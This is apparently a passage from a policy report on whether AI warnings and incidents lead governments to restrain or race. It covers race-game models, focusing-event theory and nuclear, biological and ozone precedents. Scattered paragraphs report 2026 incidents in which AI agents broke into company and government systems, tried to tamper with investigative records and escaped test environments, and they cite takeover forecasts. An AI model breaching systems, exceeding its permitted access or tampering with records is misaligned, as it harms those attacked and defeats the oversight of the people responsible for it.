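OpenAI then published data showing how little the August restriction slowed the laboratory. In the week after the restriction, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%. Because the other models already used much more computing power, the increase made up about 85% of the loss and the total barely changed. These are one company's figures for one week, but they are evidence against any government rule that restrains only a named model or a single kind of training. The rule would have to limit computing power itself, or researchers would redirect it, as they did at OpenAI.

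A voluntary pause by one company has a similar weakness, because its rivals carry on. In June, Anthropic proposed a pause that several laboratories in several countries could verify (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). A company can more easily justify a pause to repair security, because agents that attack its own systems are a problem for the business whatever its competitors do. That probably explains why the pauses came so quickly and were short.

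### Why incidents move officials and numbers do not

Political scientists call an event of this kind a focusing event. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines it as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, is concentrated on a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at the same time. The industry responsible therefore has no time to prepare its account. The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, and by August 1990 the United States had enacted the Oil Pollution Act, after Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on such a law.

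A rising index meets almost none of Birkland's conditions, because it climbs gradually, harms nobody and becomes known when a company chooses to publish it. The breaches of 2026 meet more of them, since they were sudden and suggested that worse could follow. But the direct victims were several companies and some government websites, with no injured public to demand action, and people learned of the breaches at very different times. Australia's ministers learned of the Medicare breach three months late, from the company responsible. The breaches also stopped being rare, and a tenth breach that does little damage is less of a shock than the first.

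John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why attention leads to one policy and not another by describing three separate streams of problems, proposals and politics. A law becomes possible when somebody joins them during a "policy window", which soon closes, and advocates who already have a proposal are best placed to do this. American legislators behaved much as Kingdon would expect. Lori Trahan urged Congress to pass an oversight bill she had already written with Jay Obernolte. Obernolte cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason to give the government's AI testing centre more resources. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to require developers to build "kill switches" into their models, and Josh Hawley, who opened the Senate investigation, wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause.

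Bernie Sanders was the exception. In September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Congress has let much narrower technology bills fail, and that it did little with a Senate working group's 2024 recommendation to spend at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards. Proposals to slow AI development were also at a disadvantage because nobody had drafted a limit on capabilities that legislators could readily adopt, while reporting rules and audits were ready.

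Some Republicans preferred to use existing law. Representative Eric Burlison cited the federal computer crime statute, and asked what use a regulation would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then. The statute is a poor fit because, as CyberScoop notes, it requires specific intent, and in many of the cases nobody had told the agents to break in. His point about speed is better, but Chan and colleagues give the same reason for preparing powers in advance.

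### Would an "AI Chernobyl" bring an agreement?

A much larger disaster might lead governments to slow down. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, wrote the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk that the US government commissioned. They told Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that they predict an "AI Chernobyl", an accident with a real death toll. Jeremie Harris's example is a power cut that affects 93 million people for a month and kills two million. They expect that Trump would then meet Xi Jinping directly to negotiate a slowdown. The Harrises rule out a formal treaty because the Senate would have to ratify it. They concede that nobody yet has the technology to verify that China had stopped, so they want the United States to prepare its means of enforcement now.

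Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to frontier AI development, argued the opposite in a 2022 essay, *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much*. He pointed out that COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet governments did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He reasoned that if governments could not manage that, they would not manage the harder task of coordinating on AI. The United States did suspend federal funding for the riskiest gain-of-function research in 2025, which shows that a disaster can eventually change policy. But this took five years, the United States acted alone, and it and China were still blaming each other for the pandemic.

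The quarrel over COVID-19 shows the weakest step in the Harrises' forecast. A disaster would push two rivals into an agreement only if both believed that an AI system had caused it and that their own systems could do the same. After a vast power cut, each government would first suspect an attack. Investigators might need weeks to show that nobody had ordered it, and they would depend on records held by the company responsible. The agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to tamper with such records.

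The official reactions of 2026 fit Soares's view that people would interpret warning shots according to what they already believed. Officials cited the same breaches as arguments for a ban, for liability, for a bigger testing centre and for leaving the law unchanged. The breaches hardly test the Harrises' claim, because they killed nobody. Some evidence does favour the Harrises, since the United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents in September without any disaster on the scale the Harrises describe.

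Timing is a problem for both views. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the Senate subcommittee that the recent incidents "are our warning shots" and that the world might be less lucky next time. If Christiano is right that AI systems could attempt a takeover as early as 2027, there may be few chances for an accident that frightens two governments but leaves them in charge.

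### Incidents that show a rival's strength

Some focusing events push governments to go faster. The Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed that Soviet rockets were better than Americans had assumed. Within a year the United States had founded NASA and a military research agency and was paying for science education. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones, Trump called it "a wake-up call" for American industry to focus on winning. In both cases a rival's achievement alarmed people, and the obvious response was to match it.

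A breach by AI agents can be read as a sign of capability as well as danger, because only capable agents can break into a well-run company. To officials in Beijing, the Hugging Face incident is evidence that American developers cannot fully control their systems and that those systems are very good at hacking. Anthropic's 26% figure can also be read both ways. It may worry Anthropic's own government, but a competitor will see it mainly as a measure of how far it has fallen behind Anthropic.

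The Senate hearing on the breach turned to China almost at once. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would allow uncontrolled AI agents in its own economy. His point is reasonable about control inside China, but a state can tightly control its agents at home and still want them to be as capable as possible.

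A government's response would depend heavily on who owns the agents. Australia could accept that the Medicare breach was unintended partly because the company was from an allied country, apologised and sent an executive to answer questions in Sydney. If the agent had come from a Chinese laboratory, the Australian or US government would probably have treated the breach as espionage, and strict domestic reporting rules would have seemed irrelevant.

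An incident can make a government want powerful AI more, even when it happens between allies. The Australian committee wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in the country only if they gave Australia's security agencies early access to them (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, so Australia had to find its own flaws before others did. The quickest way to find them is to use AI systems as good as the ones that broke in.

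## Why rivalry can turn a warning into a reason to speed up

A government may want powerful AI only to find flaws in its own networks, but its rivals will notice that the same system can find flaws in theirs. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. When a state takes steps to protect itself, it makes its rivals less secure. They respond with steps of their own, and all can end up in more danger even if none wanted to attack. Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

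AI is hard to classify in this way, and it is also hard to measure. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that a state can count its rival's missiles but has only imprecise tests of its rival's AI. Two governments could therefore go to war because each thought it was likely to win. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could locate an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a missile defence without gaps, leaving the enemy unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts. Rendall and colleagues reply that even unfounded fear could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

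A warning of an intelligence explosion usually contains two claims, that AI will soon be extremely powerful and that people may lose control of it. The prospect of such power makes finishing first more attractive, but the risk of losing control makes hurrying more dangerous. Researchers have used simple models of a race to work out which effect is stronger.

### How competitors cut back on safety

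*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and much of the later work starts from this model. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

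A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If enmity is 0, the teams do not mind who wins, and if it is 1, each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many competitors it has. But the extra risk matters to the team only if it wins, which is less likely when there are more teams. Each team therefore takes fewer precautions as the number of teams, *n*, grows, and the equilibrium safety level is µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

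Knowing more about the competition also tends to make the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to a race with maximum enmity and a µ of 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

A leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. But if capability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everything about each other can be safer than teams that know only about themselves. Extra teams also reduce the danger if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks.

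The information result complicates the case for having AI companies publish capability metrics. Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude leads is useful to regulators, but competitors can also use it to judge how close the race is. Secrecy is not an obvious solution, because Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that it makes it harder to build trust and therefore to reach agreement.

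However, every team in this model has to race, while governments can choose not to. The table is also for maximum enmity, where a team considers a disaster no worse than a rival's victory. People who warn about losing control of AI think a disaster would be far worse.

### When holding back pays

Suppose two countries each choose to hold or race. If both hold, each gets 0.5. If only one races, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both race, each wins half the time, which is worth 0.5 on average. But racing can cause a catastrophe, which replaces these payoffs with −10 for both. The chance of catastrophe is *p* if one country races and *q* if both do.

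A country that races alone has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*) × 1 − 10*p*. If *p* is 1%, the payoff is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. The table gives one country's expected payoffs for three pairs of risks. The numbers are illustrative.

| *p* and *q* | Both hold | It races alone | It holds while the rival races | Both race | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 1.2% | 0.50 | 0.89 | −0.10 | 0.37 | Racing is best whatever the rival does |
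| 10% and 12% | 0.50 | −0.10 | −1.00 | −0.76 | Both holding and both racing are stable |
| 10% and 20% | 0.50 | −0.10 | −1.00 | −1.60 | Holding is best whatever the rival does |

With risks of 1% and 1.2%, both countries race and get 0.37 each, although each would get 0.50 if both held. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation people usually have in mind when they call an AI race inevitable.

Suppose the risk is 10% if one country races and 12% if both do. A country then does better to hold if its rival holds, because racing alone is worth −0.10. If the rival races, joining adds only two percentage points to the risk and brings an even chance of winning, so racing is the less bad choice. Each country's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

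If the danger is 10% when one country races and 20% when both do, a country doubles the danger by joining its rival in the race. It does better to hold back even if its rival races, and the rival reasons the same way.

If its rival holds, a country does better to hold too when *p*, the total danger if one country races, is above about 4.5% with these payoffs. If the rival races, the better choice depends on how much danger the country would add by racing as well. When *p* is 10%, holding is better only if *q*, the total danger if both race, is above about 14.3%. When *p* is low and *q* is much higher, such as 3% and 10%, the countries are in a game of chicken, in which each wants to race only if the other holds and so tries to convince the other that it will not stop.

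American officials who reject restraint usually argue that China would not stop. That is a good reason to race only if a second racer adds little danger. A government therefore has to estimate how much danger its own programme adds, as well as how dangerous AI is overall.

In some published versions of the game, a second racer adds no danger. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, two countries choose between steady and accelerated development. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is larger than *c*, where *A* and *B* are the payoffs for coming first and second, *x* is the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one, and *c* is the shared cost of a dangerous AI. If *c* is larger, it is stable for both countries to develop steadily and also stable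 for both to accelerate. Since *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, a country always wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption about *c* as a limitation of their model.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong forum post by a philosophy teacher, similarly assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In a reply to a reader, its author accepts that if the loser's AI could also cause one, mutual restraint might be the only stable outcome over a range of high risks. The post is most useful on how much danger is needed to escape the prisoner's dilemma. A 10% risk is enough to make mutual restraint stable if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

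How much risk a second racer adds depends on how people would lose control of AI. If the first country to finish could prevent any later accident, the second racer would mostly affect who wins. But two hurried programmes give AI agents two chances to escape, and in 2026 agents got out of test environments at several companies. Each racer may also cut its precautions further when it has a rival, as Armstrong and colleagues found. A second racer seems more likely to add substantial risk than none, though nobody has measured it.

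A warning also makes the end of the race seem closer. Abraham and colleagues extend their game over many rounds, and artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human thinking in most work) may arrive in any of them. While its arrival is unlikely, countries care mainly about ordinary returns from AI, and they can cooperate if steady development earns more than acceleration. As its arrival becomes more likely, those returns matter less, and countries mainly weigh the prize for winning against the risk of disaster. A warning that it could arrive soon would therefore make a government that cares mostly about winning more inclined to race, and one that mostly fears disaster more inclined to cooperate.

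### When one country is ahead

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two countries, one of which is ahead in AI. They put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if the winner has raced and at zero if it has paused to maximise safety. Depending on the size of the lead and the cost of a catastrophe, both countries pause, both race, or both would pause if they trusted each other. In a fourth possible outcome, which they call subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

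In their formulas, suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice, the loser gets nothing, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then does best to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard does best to race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader's pause still makes everyone safer, cutting the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%.

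Part of the reason is that a "pause" in this model is closer to a careful race than to a moratorium. If both countries pause, one still wins, usually the leader, so the laggard gains little from an agreement. It would have more reason to join an agreement under which nobody built superintelligence, or one that shared the benefits.

Roussel and colleagues also find that mutual restraint is easier when countries are less certain that superintelligence can be built. In their model, a stable pause between evenly matched rivals requires a catastrophe to be about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Doubling the uncertainty lowers that threshold to about 0.8 times. A convincing warning would reduce the uncertainty, so it might make a pause harder unless it also convinced governments that the danger was greater. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see the danger, and cite the safety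 summits and testing institutes created since 2023. None of these slowed development, so they are weak evidence of a willingness to pause.

### Does a race defeat its own purpose?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts the assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence but argues that they are reasons not to race. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this. The paper identifies three dangers that follow from them.

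- War. If China knew that an American project would leave it defenceless, it would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. If it could steal the research instead, the United States would have no lead. The United States could escape this only if China had not noticed what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win. In the first case there would be nobody to race against, and in the last the race would be too close to leave time for safety.
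- Loss of control. For one country to gain such an advantage before others caught up, AI would have to improve extremely fast, probably through an intelligence explosion. Researchers would then have the least time to learn how to control it.
- Concentration of power. The few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could also override their own country's courts and legislature. A project meant to defend democracy might end it.

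Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. Neither country has a reason to race if it is confident that the other will cooperate, and Katzke and Futerman hope that verification can provide that confidence.

They also show why a country might race without that confidence. Suppose the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of disaster, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers equally bad. A government concerned above all with its own survival would build superintelligence. To change that choice, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building it to below 10%.

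The argument is weaker against people who do not expect a decisive advantage. Chan and colleagues note that AI capabilities might spread quickly enough to preserve the balance of power between states, and that gains in areas that favour defence could even make it more stable. A government with this view could still speed up AI for economic growth or ordinary military strength. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that US policy has mostly aimed at a general technological lead. That policy could also lead to an intelligence explosion, even if no government decided to race for superintelligence.

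Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours an American-led effort, draws the opposite conclusion from the same assumption. In a 2024 passage quoted in the LessWrong post, he argues that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could be permanent. He thinks an agreement would be unstable because "breakout" is too easy. The disagreement is about the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman value a lone race at only 2, compared with 10 for cooperation, because they think the racer would probably face war or lose control of its AI. For someone who put the risk of disaster at 1%, the payoffs would again form a prisoner's dilemma.

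China also might not attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another to stop it from doing something that looks harmless, especially while leaders dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. The warning that makes one government speed up might therefore also lead the other to attack.

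### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this fear to keep the peace. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world in which AI development stays slow because countries threaten to interfere with each other's projects, and the threat alone may be enough. The idea appeals because restraint would not require trust or a treaty. In the worked game, sabotage reduces what a country can gain by racing alone.

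Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt instead, but their objections to deterrence by sabotage don't depend on that. Such deterrence requires countries to be able to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Laboratories would therefore need security that keeps terrorists away from their models but lets foreign spies in. Training a frontier model now takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide, but that could change. A software-driven intelligence explosion might be particularly hard to spot, since it could take place inside existing data centres. A government that expected sabotage would also have a good reason to hide any sign of an intelligence explosion.

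Deterrence could also fail violently. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high, the same rating they give an American national project. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme, and the alternative is to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country. Threats of sabotage might still gain time in the early stages, when the main loss from a damaged training run is money. They look least dependable during an intelligence explosion, when a delay of a few weeks might no longer be enough and both sides would have the most to lose.

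### What the games leave out

Governments have less control over AI development than the games assume. Abraham and colleagues treat each country as one player that guides its companies, but American companies compete fiercely with each other as well as with China. A government that decided to hold back would first have to make its own companies do so. The more developers there are in the race, the more plausibly an executive can argue that one company's withdrawal would change little. Roussel and colleagues expect that more states would leave less room for a mutual pause.

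Domestic politics also affects the payoffs. Roussel and colleagues observe that the party in power in the United States is also competing to win the next presidential election, which rewards short-term decisions. Investment in data centres brings jobs and growth before the vote, while a catastrophe may come much later or never. Abraham and colleagues, however, suggest that hurried development could cause minor accidents and a public backlash, so that a country that accelerated would lose some of the advantage it wanted.

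A government has options besides holding and racing. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding the option of continuing development with more attention to safety. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster instead of trying to win the race or slow it. It would make the AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. That might reduce the fear of coming second, which drives much of the race, although a rival could mistake the preparations for an attempt to win.

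The worked game's most serious omission is probably mistaken beliefs, since it assumes that both governments know the risks and agree on them. Suppose instead that one government believes the risks are 1% and 1.2%, while the other believes they are 10% and 12%. The sceptical government races whatever its rival does. The worried one would hold if its rival did, but it expects the sceptic to race, so it races too. One sceptical government can therefore start a race between the two, even if the other is right about the danger. If the worried government instead believed the risks were 10% and 20%, it would hold and the sceptic would race alone.

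Two worried governments could still start a race if each believed that the other was not worried. Officials may easily make this mistake, because they see their rival's investments and speeches but not its private doubts. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear committed to a race to superintelligence, and that an American sprint could provoke a race.

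## Past warnings about dangerous technologies and what governments chose

The American effort to build an atomic bomb began with a warning from scientists. The United States committed itself to building one in 1942, largely because its scientists feared that Germany was ahead. It had misjudged Germany, whose officials were concluding at the same time that a bomb would take too much effort to finish during the war. Scientists have since warned governments about several other technologies, and some governments responded by limiting the technology or giving it up.

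### The warning that led to the atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted. In a passage reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the letter describes bombs of a new type as conceivable but "much less certain" than nuclear power. Einstein (1939) ended by noting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, a hint that it might be a rival. Roosevelt approved a small research programme that October because he believed the United States could not let Hitler be the only leader with such weapons, according to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). Alexander Sachs, who brought him the letter, recalled that the aim was to see that "the Nazis don't blow us up". The historian Alex Wellerstein concludes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that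 Roosevelt was at first interested in the bomb as a deterrent.

Two refugee physicists in Britain gave a fuller argument for starting at once. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, calculated that about a pound of uranium-235 could destroy the centre of a big city. They thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain because it would kill many civilians, and they had no information that anyone in Germany was working on one. But they reasoned that Germany could start such a project, that no shelter would protect people from the bomb, and that the best defence was to threaten Germany with another. Since making one would take at least several months, they argued that Britain had to begin before it knew whether Germany had begun.

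The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to study whether an atomic bomb was feasible. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but now expected a bomb to be ready by the end of 1943 and to lead to "decisive results in the war". It added that no country would want to be without such a weapon, even if the war ended first. The committee estimated that a plant would cost about £5 million. The Manhattan Project eventually cost about $2 billion, so the warning made speeding up look much cheaper than it was.

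The report changed minds in Washington. James Conant, a chemist who advised Roosevelt on war research, had wanted to shelve uranium work until after the war. But in September 1941, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014), he said that if anyone was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first". Arthur Compton, whose scientific committee gave the same reason, warned in *Report of the Uranium Committee* against letting an enemy be the first to use fission militarily.

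Roosevelt committed to building the atomic bomb in stages, with a handful of advisers and without a public debate. "No single decision created the American atomic bomb project," the Department of Energy writes in its history. According to the department's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, he told Vannevar Bush, his chief science adviser, in October 1941 to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research. He approved Bush's next report in January 1942, with the country already at war, and a full production programme that summer.

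In June 1942, with American fears of a German bomb at their height, Compton wrote that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, though he had no access to intelligence about their work. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not accept this as final while any doubt remained. According to the U.S. Army, American investigators in Strasbourg found in November 1944 what their scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. The American work continued, and its purpose shifted from deterring Germany to attacking Japan. In his account on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein names only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos once the race with Germany was over.

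The warning also reached the Soviet Union, though it was not meant to. British discussions of the MAUD report probably first alerted Soviet intelligence to the bomb, according to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*.

### The hydrogen bomb

According to Vince Houghton's study of US atomic intelligence, American experts had expected a Soviet atomic bomb no earlier than 1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The US government had earlier overestimated Germany's atomic program, and this time it had underestimated the Soviet one. Some officials wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs.

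The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to launch a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". All eight members at the meeting advised against it, although their report of 30 October gave the project a better than even chance of success within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They objected that the bomb had no natural limit on its size, could only be used by killing civilians on a vast scale, and had no known peaceful use. Six members, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted the United States never to build it. To the argument that "the Russians may succeed", they replied that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with the atomic bombs it already had.

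Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in promising not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They argued that existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that cheated. The United States never made the offer to the Soviet Union.

The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* shows that the Atomic Energy Commission's members disagreed about the hydrogen bomb and told President Harry Truman that the Commission could not settle the question. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the country could not tolerate a Soviet monopoly of the weapon. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, ordered a staff study of the hydrogen bomb and international control (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1950), but he pressed Truman to build the bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three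 chief advisers on the matter. They included the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who opposed a crash programme and recorded that the meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When his advisers said yes, he concluded that the United States had no choice, and he publicly ordered work on it to continue. In March, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying for Moscow, Truman made the work a matter of the highest urgency.

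The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union exploded a device that used some of the same fuel in August 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a 1975 article, the physicist Herbert York judged that the advisers who opposed building the bomb had been basically right. The record partly supports him, because the United States also tested a very large ordinary atomic bomb in 1952 and would not have been defenceless without a hydrogen bomb. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or stupidity. If he was right, the American programme did not cause the Soviet one, and an American pause would not have stopped it.

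### Weapons that governments limited or gave up

Nuclear testing led to the first major limit. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated inhabited Pacific islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Researchers later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Scientists petitioned for a ban, and Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to tests. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 then gave President John Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev another reason to reduce the danger.

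The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban all nuclear tests but disagreed about how to verify a ban on underground ones, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. Khrushchev offered no more than three inspections a year on Soviet soil, while the Americans asked for about seven. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 therefore banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted it on condition that underground testing continue vigorously. Fallout fell sharply, but the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing. France and China did not join, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964. The treaty protected public health but did little to slow weapons development, so it hardly counts as restraint on capabilities.

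President Richard Nixon gave up all biological weapons, which the United States had been developing since the Second World War. He ordered a review of the programme in 1969, amid criticism of American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The public was also angry that thousands of sheep had died the year before near an army site in Utah that tested nerve gas, a chemical weapon. The biologist Matthew Meselson argued that germ weapons could give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing, while the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, was one of the six advisers who had said in 1949 that the hydrogen bomb should never exist. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep an offensive programme.

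In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for Moscow to do the same, saying they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". According to his speechwriter William Safire, he intended to answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, with the Soviet Union among its sponsors, but it had no inspection system.

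After President Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, the Soviet government secretly expanded its own. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Moscow blamed on tainted meat. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that Soviet officials had never believed Nixon's announcement. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. The United States suspected from at least 1980 that the Soviets were violating the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but it did not resume its own offensive work. It did not need to, because it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. A government that thought AI gave its owner a decisive lead would have much less reason to tolerate cheating.

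### Ozone and dangerous viruses

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but production for other uses continued. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica. President Ronald Reagan's interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people could rely on hats and sunglasses, while the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted deep cuts in CFC production. Reagan backed the cuts, which his economists had calculated would save more than they cost.

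Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. DuPont, the largest producer, had dropped its opposition to international limits the year before and expected to be able to sell substitutes. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join expensive. Governments later tightened it into a near-total ban, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover around 2066. No state expected CFC production to help it defeat another, so the protocol is better evidence of how to make an agreement last than of whether rivals would make one.

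The American pause on gain-of-function research came closest to what some people now ask of AI developers, because it stopped research rather than only restricting a product. In 2011 two laboratories reported that they had each made a strain of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Critics warned that an escaped strain could start a pandemic. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom at a federal research campus. That October the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily.

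Virologists objected that the pause also held up vaccine and surveillance work, and the government soon exempted several of about 20 affected projects. After an advisory board and outside consultants assessed the risks, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review in December 2017. It had imposed the pause after accidents that killed nobody, years before COVID-19. But it could act quickly because it was paying for the research. A funding pause would have little effect on AI companies that raise their own money.

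### What distinguishes the choices

The table compares the six cases on the factors that seem most likely to matter to a government warned about AI. The entries describe what officials believed when they decided, which was sometimes wrong.

| Case and choice | Rival believed close? | Military value | Visible harm | Substitute available | Ability to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–42: sped up | Yes, Germany (wrongly) | Possibly decisive | None | None | None in wartime |
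| Hydrogen bomb, 1950: sped up | Yes, the Soviet Union | High, but disputed | None from the new weapon | Atomic bombs, though Truman was not satisfied | Tests probably detectable, research not |
| Test ban, 1963: limited | Yes, the Soviet Union | High | Fallout | Underground tests | Good for the banned tests |
| Biological weapons, 1969–72: gave up | Yes, the Soviet Union | Low beside nuclear weapons | Little, and none from germs | Nuclear weapons | Almost none |
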